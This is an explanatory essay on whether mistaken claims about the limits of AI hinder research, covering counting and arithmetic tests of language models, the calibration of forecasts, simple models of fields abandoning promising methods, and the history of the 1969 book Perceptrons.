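# Do Overly Pessimistic Claims About the Limits of AI Hinder Research?

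## What it means to overstate or understate what AI can do

A limit claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that AI systems cannot do something, or will not do it by a given date. "Language models cannot count" is a recent example. Scientists, philosophers and journalists have made such claims since the field began in the 1950s, often to correct someone else's exaggeration. Some have held for decades, and others proved wrong soon after publication. Researchers disagree about how much damage the mistaken claims do, particularly whether they lead people to give up work that would have succeeded.

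A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic units, with adjustable numbers (weights) on the connections between them. Training sets the weights by feeding in examples, measuring how wrong the output is, and shifting each weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next token, a chunk of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. Until recently, models famously could not count the r's in "strawberry" because, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, they receive the word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters. Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

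Spelling is a special case, though, and the claim about counting is broader. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. They lengthened the string step by step to find the point at which the model no longer usually gave the exact count. Every measurement that gave a clear result had such a point, whereas a person with a pencil has no such limit. The median was 50 items and the best was 627, while Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models in the study, reached 317.

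### Four readings of one claim

The claim that "language models cannot count" could mean that a particular system failed a particular test, that current systems fail, that the method behind them cannot succeed, or that no machine can count. People easily shift from one of these claims to another, but each needs quite different evidence.

To establish that one system failed one test, a record of the run is enough, provided it gives the model version, the prompt, the settings and the scoring rule. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, supplies records of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, under the instruction to answer with only the integer, gave 10314 for 127 × 82 (it is 10414), and it got wrong whether 11000 contains an even number of 1s. The settings matter more than one might expect. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model's default reasoning effort is "none", so a user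 who leaves that setting alone is testing a model that does no separate reasoning before it answers. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of 300 logic puzzles, GPT-5.2 gave 81 times as many correct answers at the highest reasoning setting as at "none", even though 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before returning anything. (The setting doesn't explain everything: Sato found that the reasoning version, too, often misjudged whether a short string of parentheses was balanced.)

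Elicitation refers to the prompts, tools, time and computing budget that a tester uses to get a model's best results. It rests on an older distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI with the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question. Similarly, a model may assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one but be unable to reply in the format the test requires. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has an ability.

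A claim that current AI systems fail at a task should rest on tests of the best systems available at a stated date, with a serious effort to get their best performance. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. The accuracy of all six models that worked unaided fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when allowed to run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. So "AI cannot add long numbers" was a fair description of the unaided models, but not of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a Python interpreter. The models were also already ageing when the paper came out in February 2026, so readers need a date to know which systems "current" refers to.

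For counting, the evidence that current systems fail is stronger. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Giving a model a tool doesn't automatically fix the problem either. When they asked two models to copy the sequence into a tool, both made mistakes after a few hundred items, though a program that read the text directly would avoid this. But the exact limit depends on how one asks. One model counted to 89 with commas between the letters and only to 19 with section signs.

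Repeated failures alone cannot show that a method is bound to fail. That takes a proof whose assumptions fit the system, or an explanation of the failure that still holds after attempts to get around the obstacle. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used standard training to teach a small transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, and it got fewer than 1% right. A network with 12 layers instead of two did no better. These results did not show that transformers cannot learn multiplication, because the same two-layer network got 100% right when trained differently. Its training examples at first included the written working, and the researchers then removed the steps a few at a time until only the question and answer were left. Standard training had stalled on the middle digits of the product, which depend on many pairs of digits at once.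 The failure was therefore one of a training procedure at certain model sizes. Size also mattered, since the paper cites earlier work in which a far larger model, with two billion weights, reached 95%.

Proofs can also mislead in this way. *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper on transformers, proves that if a model has a fixed chance of error at each step of a long multiplication, the chance of a wrong final answer approaches certainty as the numbers being multiplied grow. Bie and colleagues found a similar pattern in addition problems. If a model has probability p of making an error at each of n places in a sum, its chance of a correct answer is about (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 such places, that chance is 37% if p is 1%, and 99% if p is 0.01%. The theorem holds in both cases, but accuracy at the lengths that matter in practice depends on the size of p, which can only be found by measurement.

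The broadest reading of "AI can't do this" is that no machine can, which requires a proof about every possible machine or an argument from the meaning of the words. This is false for counting, because a few lines of ordinary code can count the characters in any string that fits in memory. Claims this broad more often concern words like "truth" or "understanding". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems cannot make truthful claims, since their output follows from their architecture and data. That argument rests on what it takes for a claim to be truthful, so no test score could refute it, and it can't be used to predict how often the next model's answers will be correct.

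Dai and Fan retreated from a verdict on the method to a description of the systems they tested when they revised their counting study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. In the first version, dated 3 May 2026, they wrote that "all LLMs are incapable of basic counting" (LLMs are large language models) and that all models lack open-ended logical generalization. In the revision, they note that no theoretical result predicts or forbids counting at any length, and that they have not shown that a model which counts badly cannot do long tasks. The measurements show the same overall pattern in both versions.

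### Overclaiming, underclaiming, hype and calibration

Overclaiming means saying that AI systems can do more than the evidence shows, and underclaiming means saying or implying that they can do less. The term "underclaiming" comes from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), which discusses how Bowman's own field, natural language processing, reports its failures. The evidence above supports the claim that Claude Fable 5 usually counts repeated letters correctly up to about 300. Saying that it "can count" would be overclaiming, and saying that it "cannot count" would be underclaiming.

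Hype here means widespread overclaiming by companies, the press or researchers. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, uses a stricter definition that counts any claim about AI's performance or capabilities without solid empirical or theoretical support. By that standard, a lucky guess is hype even if it comes true, and this view has some merit. Bowman cites a 2018 paper that announced human parity in machine translation as a clear case of hype. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that the same claim looked much more reasonable by 2025. It was still an overclaim in 2018, because the evidence at the time did not support it. The same rule must apply to claims about AI's limits, so one that later proves wrong was not necessarily an underclaim when it was made.

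Claims about the future can be judged by their calibration, which is how well the stated confidence matches outcomes. Suppose three forecasters look at the same list of 50 things that AI cannot yet do, and each estimates the chance that it will do them within two years. Anna gives every item 20%, Ben 2%, and Carla 60%. Two years later, AI systems can do ten of them. Anna expected ten, so she is well calibrated. Ben expected one and was too pessimistic, while Carla expected thirty and was too optimistic.

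It takes many forecasts to see this. If there had been only one item and it had come true, Carla would have looked like the best forecaster of the three. Even fifty items may provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one better model can achieve several of them at once. Calibration is also only part of forecasting skill, since Anna's estimate of 20% for every item doesn't help identify which ten to expect.

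### Truth, influence and harm

Much of the argument about pessimism conflates three questions: whether a claim about AI's limits is true, whether it changes what researchers and funders do, and whether that change is harmful.

A false claim may do no harm because nobody acts on it, and it may even prompt research. Reports of failure have done so in work on multiplication, at least. The title *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* reads as a claim about a limit, but Bai and colleagues looked for the cause and found a remedy. A year later, *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) took up the same problem. It still described multi-digit multiplication as brittle for the leading models, but trained small transformers to do it without writing out the intermediate steps.

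A true claim about AI's limits may save money. For example, anyone planning to train a somewhat larger network in the standard way on four-digit multiplication now has good reason to spend the budget on something else. But a true claim can also mislead if a funder hears "current systems fail" and concludes that the method will never succeed.

Misjudging a project's chance of success can be costly. In a hypothetical case, a project needs $1 million and would be worth $10 million if it succeeded. If the true chance of success is 20%, the project is worth $2 million on average, and the funder should pay for it. If a reviewer understates the chance as 2%, the project seems to be worth only $200,000, so the funder declines and gives up an expected gain of $1 million. If the true chance is instead 5% and the reviewer overstates it as 60%, the funder pays for a project worth $500,000 on average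 and has an expected loss of $500,000. The full cost of either mistake also depends on how the money would otherwise have been used. If the funder who declined the good project found another just as good, the bad advice did no damage.

### The two camps

Those who worry most about hype point first to its effects on people outside research. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes how, in emergencies, marketing that presents AI as close to superhuman can lead well-meaning organizations to rely on machine translation for people who speak other languages, on the assumption that something is better than nothing. But a system may translate poorly even in a language it supports, and a bad translation in an emergency can have dire consequences. Thais adds that exaggeration distorts research by rewarding some directions over others, and leads governments into bad policy. On this view, stating limits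 bluntly protects the public, and that makes occasional excess caution acceptable.

The other camp worries about people denying progress. Bowman argues that a field that leaves misleading negative claims uncorrected will waste time on problems it does not have. He also thinks underclaiming works against the aims of many people who do it. The operator of a biased hiring or content-moderation system can see that it serves their purposes. If researchers say the system understands nothing, the operator has little reason to believe them when they correctly say that it harms people. A society that hears only about failures will also prepare badly for systems that work. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues more narrowly that linguists hinder useful analysis when they hold models to the requirements of their own theories.

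The two camps disagree less than their quarrels suggest. Bowman calls hype real and harmful, and wants the same standards of evidence applied to claims that overstate AI and claims that understate it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite forms of the same mistake, and recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform. The camps still disagree mainly about which error is more common and which does more harm, and both are questions of fact.

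Both sides have something to gain from their claims. Thais puts private investment in AI in 2022 at about $93.5 billion, 18 times the figure for 2013, and notes that many leading academics receive money from technology companies. The Chinese company Baidu was caught cheating on a well-known image-recognition benchmark to get better results to advertise. But researchers can also attract headlines and advance their careers by finding surprising failures, and Sato lists the automatic production of surprising results among the benefits of his way of testing. There is also funding for work on the dangers of powerful AI. Bowman counted over $200 million from a single foundation for research on catastrophic risks, and Apple and the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt supported his own paper. These interests are a reason to check a claim, but they aren't evidence that it is false.

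### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models, small mathematical descriptions of how researchers learn and choose their projects, can show the conditions under which a mistaken belief in a limit could stop research, but they cannot show that one has. An impossibility proof establishes what a precisely described kind of machine cannot do, and the record of how people read it shows whether they applied it only to that kind of machine. Funding histories, including those of the "AI winters" (periods of sharply reduced funding and interest), come closest to showing influence, because one can compare budgets before and after an official verdict. But governments cut budgets for several reasons at once, and the verdict may be only one of them.

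Studies of research papers can measure how often authors generalize a failure beyond the systems that failed, but not what readers did as a result. Rerunning old tests on newer systems shows which limits held, though people may prefer to rerun tests they expect the newer systems to pass. Forecasting records are the best evidence on calibration because the forecasters committed to numbers and dates. Public predictions by well-known critics and enthusiasts are fewer and usually vaguer, but they are the ones that reached the public. Observed consequences, such as a failed product or a danger that people dismissed too early, bear directly on harm, but it is hard to establish what would have happened if someone had described the technology correctly.

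## How a mistaken belief in a limit can stop research: simple models

If the researchers in a field wrongly believe that an approach is hopeless, they will stop working on it and so won't get the results that could correct their belief. If they wrongly believe that it is promising, they will try it, and the failures will sooner or later change their minds. Both mistakes are harmful, but mistaken pessimism can last much longer.

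### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every new project in a field belongs to one of two programmes. Programme A is familiar, and everyone knows that half of its projects succeed. Programme B is new, and nobody knows that 60% of its projects would succeed. The researchers start with a uniform prior, meaning they consider every success rate for B between 0 and 1 equally likely. Their best estimate of B's rate after some trials is then (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). They pool their results and choose B for the next project whenever its estimated rate is at least 0.5.

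At first the estimate is 1/2, so they try B. If that project fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and they return to A, where they learn nothing more about B. If it succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3 and they continue. The estimate stays at or above 1/2 as long as B has had at least as many successes as failures, so they abandon B the first time failures outnumber successes.

Let x be the chance of that. The first project fails with probability 0.4, and the field quits at once. It succeeds with probability 0.6, and the field then quits only if later failures come to outnumber later successes by two. Failures gain each step of that lead with chance x, so they gain both with chance x². Therefore x = 0.4 + 0.6x², which has the solutions 2/3 (0.4/0.6) and 1. Successes outnumber failures in the long run, so an early lead may never disappear, which rules out 1 and leaves 2/3. A field with no prejudice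 against the better programme therefore still abandons it two times out of three, in most of those cases after a single failed project.

Small changes in the starting belief have a large effect. Suppose a respected critic persuades the field to begin as though it had already seen B fail once. The estimate starts at 1/3, so the field never tries B. If enthusiasts instead persuade it to begin as though B had already succeeded twice, the estimate starts at 3/4. Failures must then outnumber successes by three before the field quits, which has a probability of (2/3)³, or about 30%.

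The same optimism is wasteful if B is the worse programme, with a success rate of 0.4. The equation becomes x = 0.6 + 0.4x², whose solutions are 1 and 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the field is certain to quit eventually. Failures outnumber successes by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per trial, so the neutral field quits after an average of 5 trials and the optimistic field after 15. Each trial of B yields 0.4 successes, compared with 0.5 for A, so on average the neutral field loses 0.5 successes and the optimistic field loses 1.5.

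A missed opportunity leads to a larger loss, because the field loses 0.1 successes on every later project that goes to A instead of a better B. The expected losses over 1,000 projects are as follows.

| Starting belief about B | Chance that the field gives up a better B | Successes lost if B is better (0.6) | Successes lost if B is worse (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One imagined failure | 100% | 100 | 0 |
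| Neutral | 67% | 66 | 0.5 |
| Two imagined successes | 30% | 29 | 1.5 |

Compared with the neutral start, an optimistic start yields about 37 more successes if B is the better programme and one fewer if it is worse. If those are the only two possibilities, optimism raises the expected number of successes as long as B has at least a 3% chance of being better. With only 100 projects ahead, the gain if B is better falls to about 4 successes, and the required chance rises to about 20%.

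Independent groups offer another protection. If five groups each start neutral and never see each other's results, the chance that all of them abandon B when it is better is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. But when B is worse, all five have to find that out for themselves, and they lose 2.5 successes in total.

A historian could not tell a good decision to quit from a bad one using the trials alone. A neutral field always quits with exactly one more failure than success, and any such record is two-thirds as likely if B's true rate is 0.6 as if it is 0.4. If the two rates were equally likely to begin with, a field that quits is right 60% of the time, whether it quits after one trial or after 99.

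### Why pessimistic errors last

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. They studied learning and competition in organizations, and showed that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. Slower learning, less precise learning and even a worse memory reduce this bias, but they also make people more likely to persist with poor options.

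A researcher can come to underestimate an option without abandoning it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero and only one more if they did not. An early average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17, on average, after the ten extra samples, whereas an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after the one extra sample. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.141 and 59% are negative, even though every learner calculates correctly. Learners who properly account for sample size are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so a field that keeps doing even a little work on an unpopular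 approach should eventually correct itself.

Denrell cites good experimental support for the effect in individuals, and field data on the risks executives take. This evidence concerns people choosing between gambles or deciding whom to trust, and choosing a research programme may be different.

Computer scientists study the same dilemma as the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines with unknown odds. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models a long line of people who each see all earlier results and then choose one of two options. With some probability, nearly everyone chooses the worse option. As long as the starting data don't settle which option is better, the guaranteed minimum chance of this failure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of starting samples, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data.

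Pessimism does not help these people, even when they are equally cautious about both options. But a small share of optimists is enough to help everyone a great deal, because the optimists keep trying the doubtful option and the others see what happens. This is true even if the optimists are wrong about most of the things they try.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, found that people usually don't explore enough even when each makes several choices and could benefit from their own exploration. If each person makes a fixed number of choices and every trial carries a small penalty, the group can still give up on the better option. One exception is when a single trial reveals an option's value exactly and a person needs only one good result out of two attempts, because the first person then tries both. Earlier work that the 2023 paper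 reviews also shows that a group can do well without deliberate exploration when its members face sufficiently varied situations, since the best choice for one member then provides information for the rest.

### Dividing a field between rival methods

In the worked example, the pooled evidence leads every researcher to the same choice. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a scientific community should want that. In his example, chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so everyone uses it, and the community never finds the structure if only model-building can.

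In one version of the argument, a method's chance of success with n people working on it is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. If N people are divided between two methods and at most one method can work, the best number to assign to the more promising method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / (2k), where p₁ is that method's value of p and p₂ is the other's.

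Suppose, with invented numbers, that this formula applies to 20 chemists, with p = 0.6 for crystallography, p = 0.3 for model-building and k = 0.2 for both. If all 20 use crystallography, the community has a 59% chance of finding the structure. The best division is 12 on crystallography and 8 on model-building, which raises the chance to about 79%.

Kitcher then pointed out that selfish motives may achieve part of what a planner would. Suppose each chemist wants to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, and some chemists move to the other one. With the numbers above, 15 chemists settle on one method and 5 on the other, and the community's chance of success is 76%.

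But this arrangement can fail when people underestimate the less popular method. If the chemists believe that p for model-building is 0.15, half its true value, the first person to switch would expect a 2.7% chance of winning the prize, compared with 2.9% for staying with the more popular method. Nobody would switch, though a planner with the same mistaken belief would still assign six or seven people to model-building. Halving a method's apparent prospects can therefore leave nobody using it to compete for the prize, even when the community should keep it going. It would help if a laboratory director could move a whole team at once, one of the remedies Kitcher considers for methods that need a critical mass.

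Continental drift is a historical case of this kind. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had seemingly rigorous demonstrations that no force could move the continents. Most geologists accepted this mistaken claim, but a few, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory. Kitcher thinks this was better for science than if they had given up too, even if the theory did look implausible at the time.

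### Communication and the ulcer story

The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked whether scientists might reach the truth more often if they communicated less. In his computer simulations, scientists chose between two methods with almost equal success rates, 0.5 and 0.501 in one version, and learned from their own results and those of their contacts. When every scientist saw all the results, an unlucky run could turn the whole group against the better method. When each scientist had only two contacts, the group took longer to agree but was right more often. Zollman concluded in 2010 that a field needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives but eventually ends. Stubborn starting beliefs could also provide this diversity, but when combined with limited communication they kept groups divided for too long.

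*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that less communication helps only when learning is hard, which requires a small group, little data collected at a time, and two nearly equal methods. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the advantage was under two percentage points when the better method's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525 and above. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 0.501, the sparse group was right 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the sparse group needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

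Transient diversity helped in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discussed, but they think there are better ways to get it than withholding data. For example, researchers could keep exploring both options, or require more evidence before rejecting a theory. In the worked example, if B is better and the field commits to 25 trials before judging it, there is only a 15% chance that those trials will produce more failures than successes. That is nearly as good as having five isolated groups, and no one has to withhold data. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* goes further and argues that many known ways of improving group decisions work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

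Zollman's main historical illustration has held up less well. We now know that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is the major cause of peptic ulcers, an idea that doctors neglected for decades. In the usual account, they dropped it because of a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, using an unsuitable stain. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". Palmer's study could hardly have caused the neglect, since researchers were already paying little attention to bacteria.

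The authors name several other possible reasons for the decline. Researchers had failed to replicate early bacterial studies, treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work, and doctors were increasingly interested in stress. The case still resembles the worked example in that a few early failures and a tolerable alternative may be enough to end interest in a good idea. But it no longer shows how a single, widely read negative result can mislead a whole field, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that other clear examples will be easy to find.

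### Expectations that change the outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) gave a name to false beliefs that lead people to make them true. His example, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, was an invented bank run in which depositors fear that their bank will fail, withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail.

Whether a claim about a limit can be self-fulfilling depends on its wording. If everyone abandons Programme B because they mistakenly believe that "B cannot work", that claim remains false. But the claim that "B will produce nothing in the next ten years" comes true because people believed it, and the lack of results may then look like confirmation that B cannot work. This also makes forecasters' records harder to interpret, because someone with enough influence over budgets could be well calibrated about a neglected approach without knowing anything about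 its merits.

Optimistic expectations can also help sustain research. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is an editorial about the field that studies how visions of the future affect research and innovation. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that many technological ventures depend on promises for momentum, especially before they have a product and while they still need investment. If so, correcting an exaggeration may take money away from an approach that needed it to succeed, though enthusiasm will not rescue an approach that cannot work.

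### What the models leave out

The worked example assumes that all trials are equally quick and cheap. A real trial of a research programme may take a decade and an expensive machine, and dozens of programmes may be competing for the money. If a field gives two imagined successes to each of 100 new programmes that are all worse than A, it loses 150 successes before it has rejected them all, compared with 50 from a neutral start. Pessimism based on good evidence is valuable here because people can use it to decide which trials to skip. The example also assumes that B's success rate never changes. An approach may fail today because computers are too slow and succeed in ten years, so a field that was right to abandon it can later be wrong not to try it again.

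Rival funders make a complete halt less likely, since one may support what another has rejected. As with the five isolated groups, this works only if the funders judge independently. If all five groups accept the same mistaken claim that B fails, none of them tries it, and the chance that the field misses B rises from 13% to 100%. A verdict that everyone accepts is therefore more harmful than private doubts, whether it comes from a government review that leads to funding cuts or from a mathematical proof such as those in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on an early type of neural network.

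Optimism about one approach can also lead researchers to neglect others. If they believe that A succeeds 80% of the time, they will ignore B even if no one has criticized it. In the model, this mistake corrects itself because they are using A and will notice that only half the projects succeed. In practice, people who have built careers and laboratories around A may be slow to abandon it, so hype about one approach can crowd out others for years.

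Finally, the models assume that bad news drives people away, but some researchers treat it as a challenge, as they did when transformers failed at multiplication. Denrell proves that the bias reverses when learners sample more after poor early results than after good ones. A critic who says exactly what fails and makes the test easy to repeat may therefore increase research on a problem, even if the critic expects all of it to fail.

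## Proofs that a kind of machine cannot do something, and how they were read

The proofs most often blamed for stopping a line of AI research are in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is about an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented. The book's theorems are correct, but much of the popular account of what happened is doubtful. According to that account, the book showed that neural networks could not compute even a very simple function, researchers abandoned them, and the field lost almost twenty years.

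### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron has a "retina" of input points, each on or off. Each association unit is connected to some of these points and passes a signal to an output unit, which adds up the weights of its active connections and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only these weights. The Mark I, a hardware version built by Rosenblatt's team, had 400 photocells, 512 association units, 8 output units, and electric motors that adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt had a training rule that always finds suitable weights after a finite number of corrections if such weights exist, but it was an open question which tasks have them.

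A single threshold unit connected directly to two inputs cannot compute exclusive-or, the function that is 1 when exactly one input is on. To compute it with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, the unit would have to meet four conditions.

| First input | Second input | The unit should | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | stay silent | 0 ≤ θ |
| on | off | fire | w₁ > θ |
| off | on | fire | w₂ > θ |
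| on | on | stay silent | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can produce weights that satisfy all the conditions.

One extra unit solves the exclusive-or problem if it fires only when both inputs are on and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. With direct weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit receives 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. Engineers knew this years before 1969. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based partly on interviews with the people involved, quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single trained layer. Hawkins added that nobody had found a general rule for training the units in between (now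 called hidden units). This small result was an excellent guide to research because it showed researchers what to add to the machine and which problem they had to solve first, and all the main groups went to work on that problem.

The theorems in *Perceptrons* are more general. Minsky and Papert let each association unit compute any function, but restricted how many retina points it could take as input. They called the largest number of points that any unit needs the "order" of the perceptron. They wanted the order to stay small, because the appeal of such a machine was that it combined many simple, local observations in parallel.

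One of their results concerns parity, or whether the number of points that are on is odd. A perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the retina. Exclusive-or is parity for two points, so a unit connected to both is enough. The Mark I allowed each association unit up to 40 connections, so with suitable wiring the machine could have computed exclusive-or. Parity over its whole retina would have required a unit with 400 connections.

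Another result concerns connectedness, meaning whether the points that are on form a single piece. The order this requires grows without limit as the retina gets larger, and it is many hundreds for a retina of 100 by 100 points. The proof is simplest for association units that each take input from only a small disc of the retina. Minsky and Papert drew a long figure in two pieces. A change at either end makes it one piece, but both changes together leave it in two. No unit covers both ends, so the left change adds some amount a to the total and the right change adds some amount b, whatever happens at the other end. The total has to exceed the threshold with a alone and with b alone, but not with neither or with both. These are the same four conditions as for exclusive-or, and they cannot all hold.

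Minsky and Papert stressed that an ordinary computer program finds both tasks easy. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people find them hard. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* had two patterns, one connected and one not, that are hard to tell apart by eye. This is a good defense of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it does little for anyone who wanted a useful machine.

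None of these theorems covers the much larger class of networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to those networks, but they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". That judgement was wrong, since today's leading AI systems are all networks with many trained layers.

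### The book and the collapse of the field

Many readers treated the guess as part of the proof. Papert conceded in 1988 that AI researchers had taken the book as proof that neural nets were "universally bad". In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He said this was because he and Papert had spent a year too long on the book and finished all the easy problems, so students had nothing left to do. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout this period and taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, also remembered a dampening effect, but he attributed it to Minsky and Papert's hostility and their sweeping conclusions about the whole field.

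The dates do not fit the popular account, however. Of the three main American groups in the early 1960s, two had left the field by about 1966. Bernard Widrow, who led one at Stanford University, told Olazaran that he stopped working on neural networks because his group had repeatedly tried and failed to train more than one layer. Meanwhile, his rule for training a single unit was proving very useful in antennas, and engineers elsewhere soon used it in modems and in devices that remove echoes from telephone lines.

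The other group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had the same difficulty with hidden units and was running out of money. It moved to symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach its members the programming language LISP, and then built a robot called Shakey. Perceptrons already had a bad name several years before the book came out. Charles Rosen, who led the group, recalled that it took up to two years to get the robot funded, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

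Publication data put the turning point at about the same time. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched a large database of scientific literature for terms typical of each approach and found 65,522 publications on symbolic AI and 106,278 on neural networks. They compared how often researchers cited the two groups of publications from 1935 to 2005. Citations to symbolic AI gained on those to neural networks from the early 1960s and exceeded them from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s.

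These data may exaggerate the low point for neural networks, because the search terms include "perceptron" and "deep learning" but not "associative memory" or "self-organization", which several neural network researchers were working on in the 1970s. But this would not explain why the decline began before 1969. Cardon and colleagues describe the book as an excommunication with definitive consequences, which is hard to reconcile with their own chronology. They also write that it showed that neural networks could not compute exclusive-or, although they mention in the same sentence that it dealt with a simplified, single-layer version.

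The publication date doesn't entirely clear Minsky and Papert, because their campaign began long before the book appeared. Minsky was quarrelling with Rosenblatt at conferences in the late 1950s, and he published some of his main objections in 1961. He and Papert decided to write the book soon after Papert came to MIT in 1963. Minsky was also an occasional consultant to the SRI group. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. The researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these arguments had made a difference by the mid-1960s. It's impossible to say how much, because the training experiments were failing at the same time, which also gave people a reason to leave the field.

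Funding was very unequal. Rosenblatt's main sponsor was the US Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff of that office said that it had funds at the level of $40,000 to $50,000, whereas the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could provide hundreds of thousands or millions. ARPA favoured symbolic AI. According to a study that Cardon and colleagues cite, a small group of symbolic AI researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research from 1964 to 1974.

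Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out. But a colleague at Cornell University said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. The colleague blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the 1970 defence budget that limited military funding to research with direct military relevance. Neither man blamed the book. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the original project at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that more money would have helped, because the electronics of the time were not good enough for the machines Rosenblatt wanted.

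Rosenblatt had also invited a backlash. At a press event in 1958, his team showed a simulated perceptron that had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view, with 97 of 100 trials correct. He told reporters that later versions would recognize people and call out their names, and that with one more difficult step they would translate speech between languages. But the perceptron treated two shapes as similar if they covered nearly the same points on the retina, so it could not have told squares from triangles if both appeared in varying positions.

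Rosenblatt was much franker with his fellow scientists. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train earlier layers, and he described separating a figure from its background as one of the most baffling obstacles. His hype did need correcting, then, but critics could have corrected it fully by quoting his own technical work. The theorems further corrected claims about single-layer machines, and only the guess about multilayer networks went beyond the evidence.

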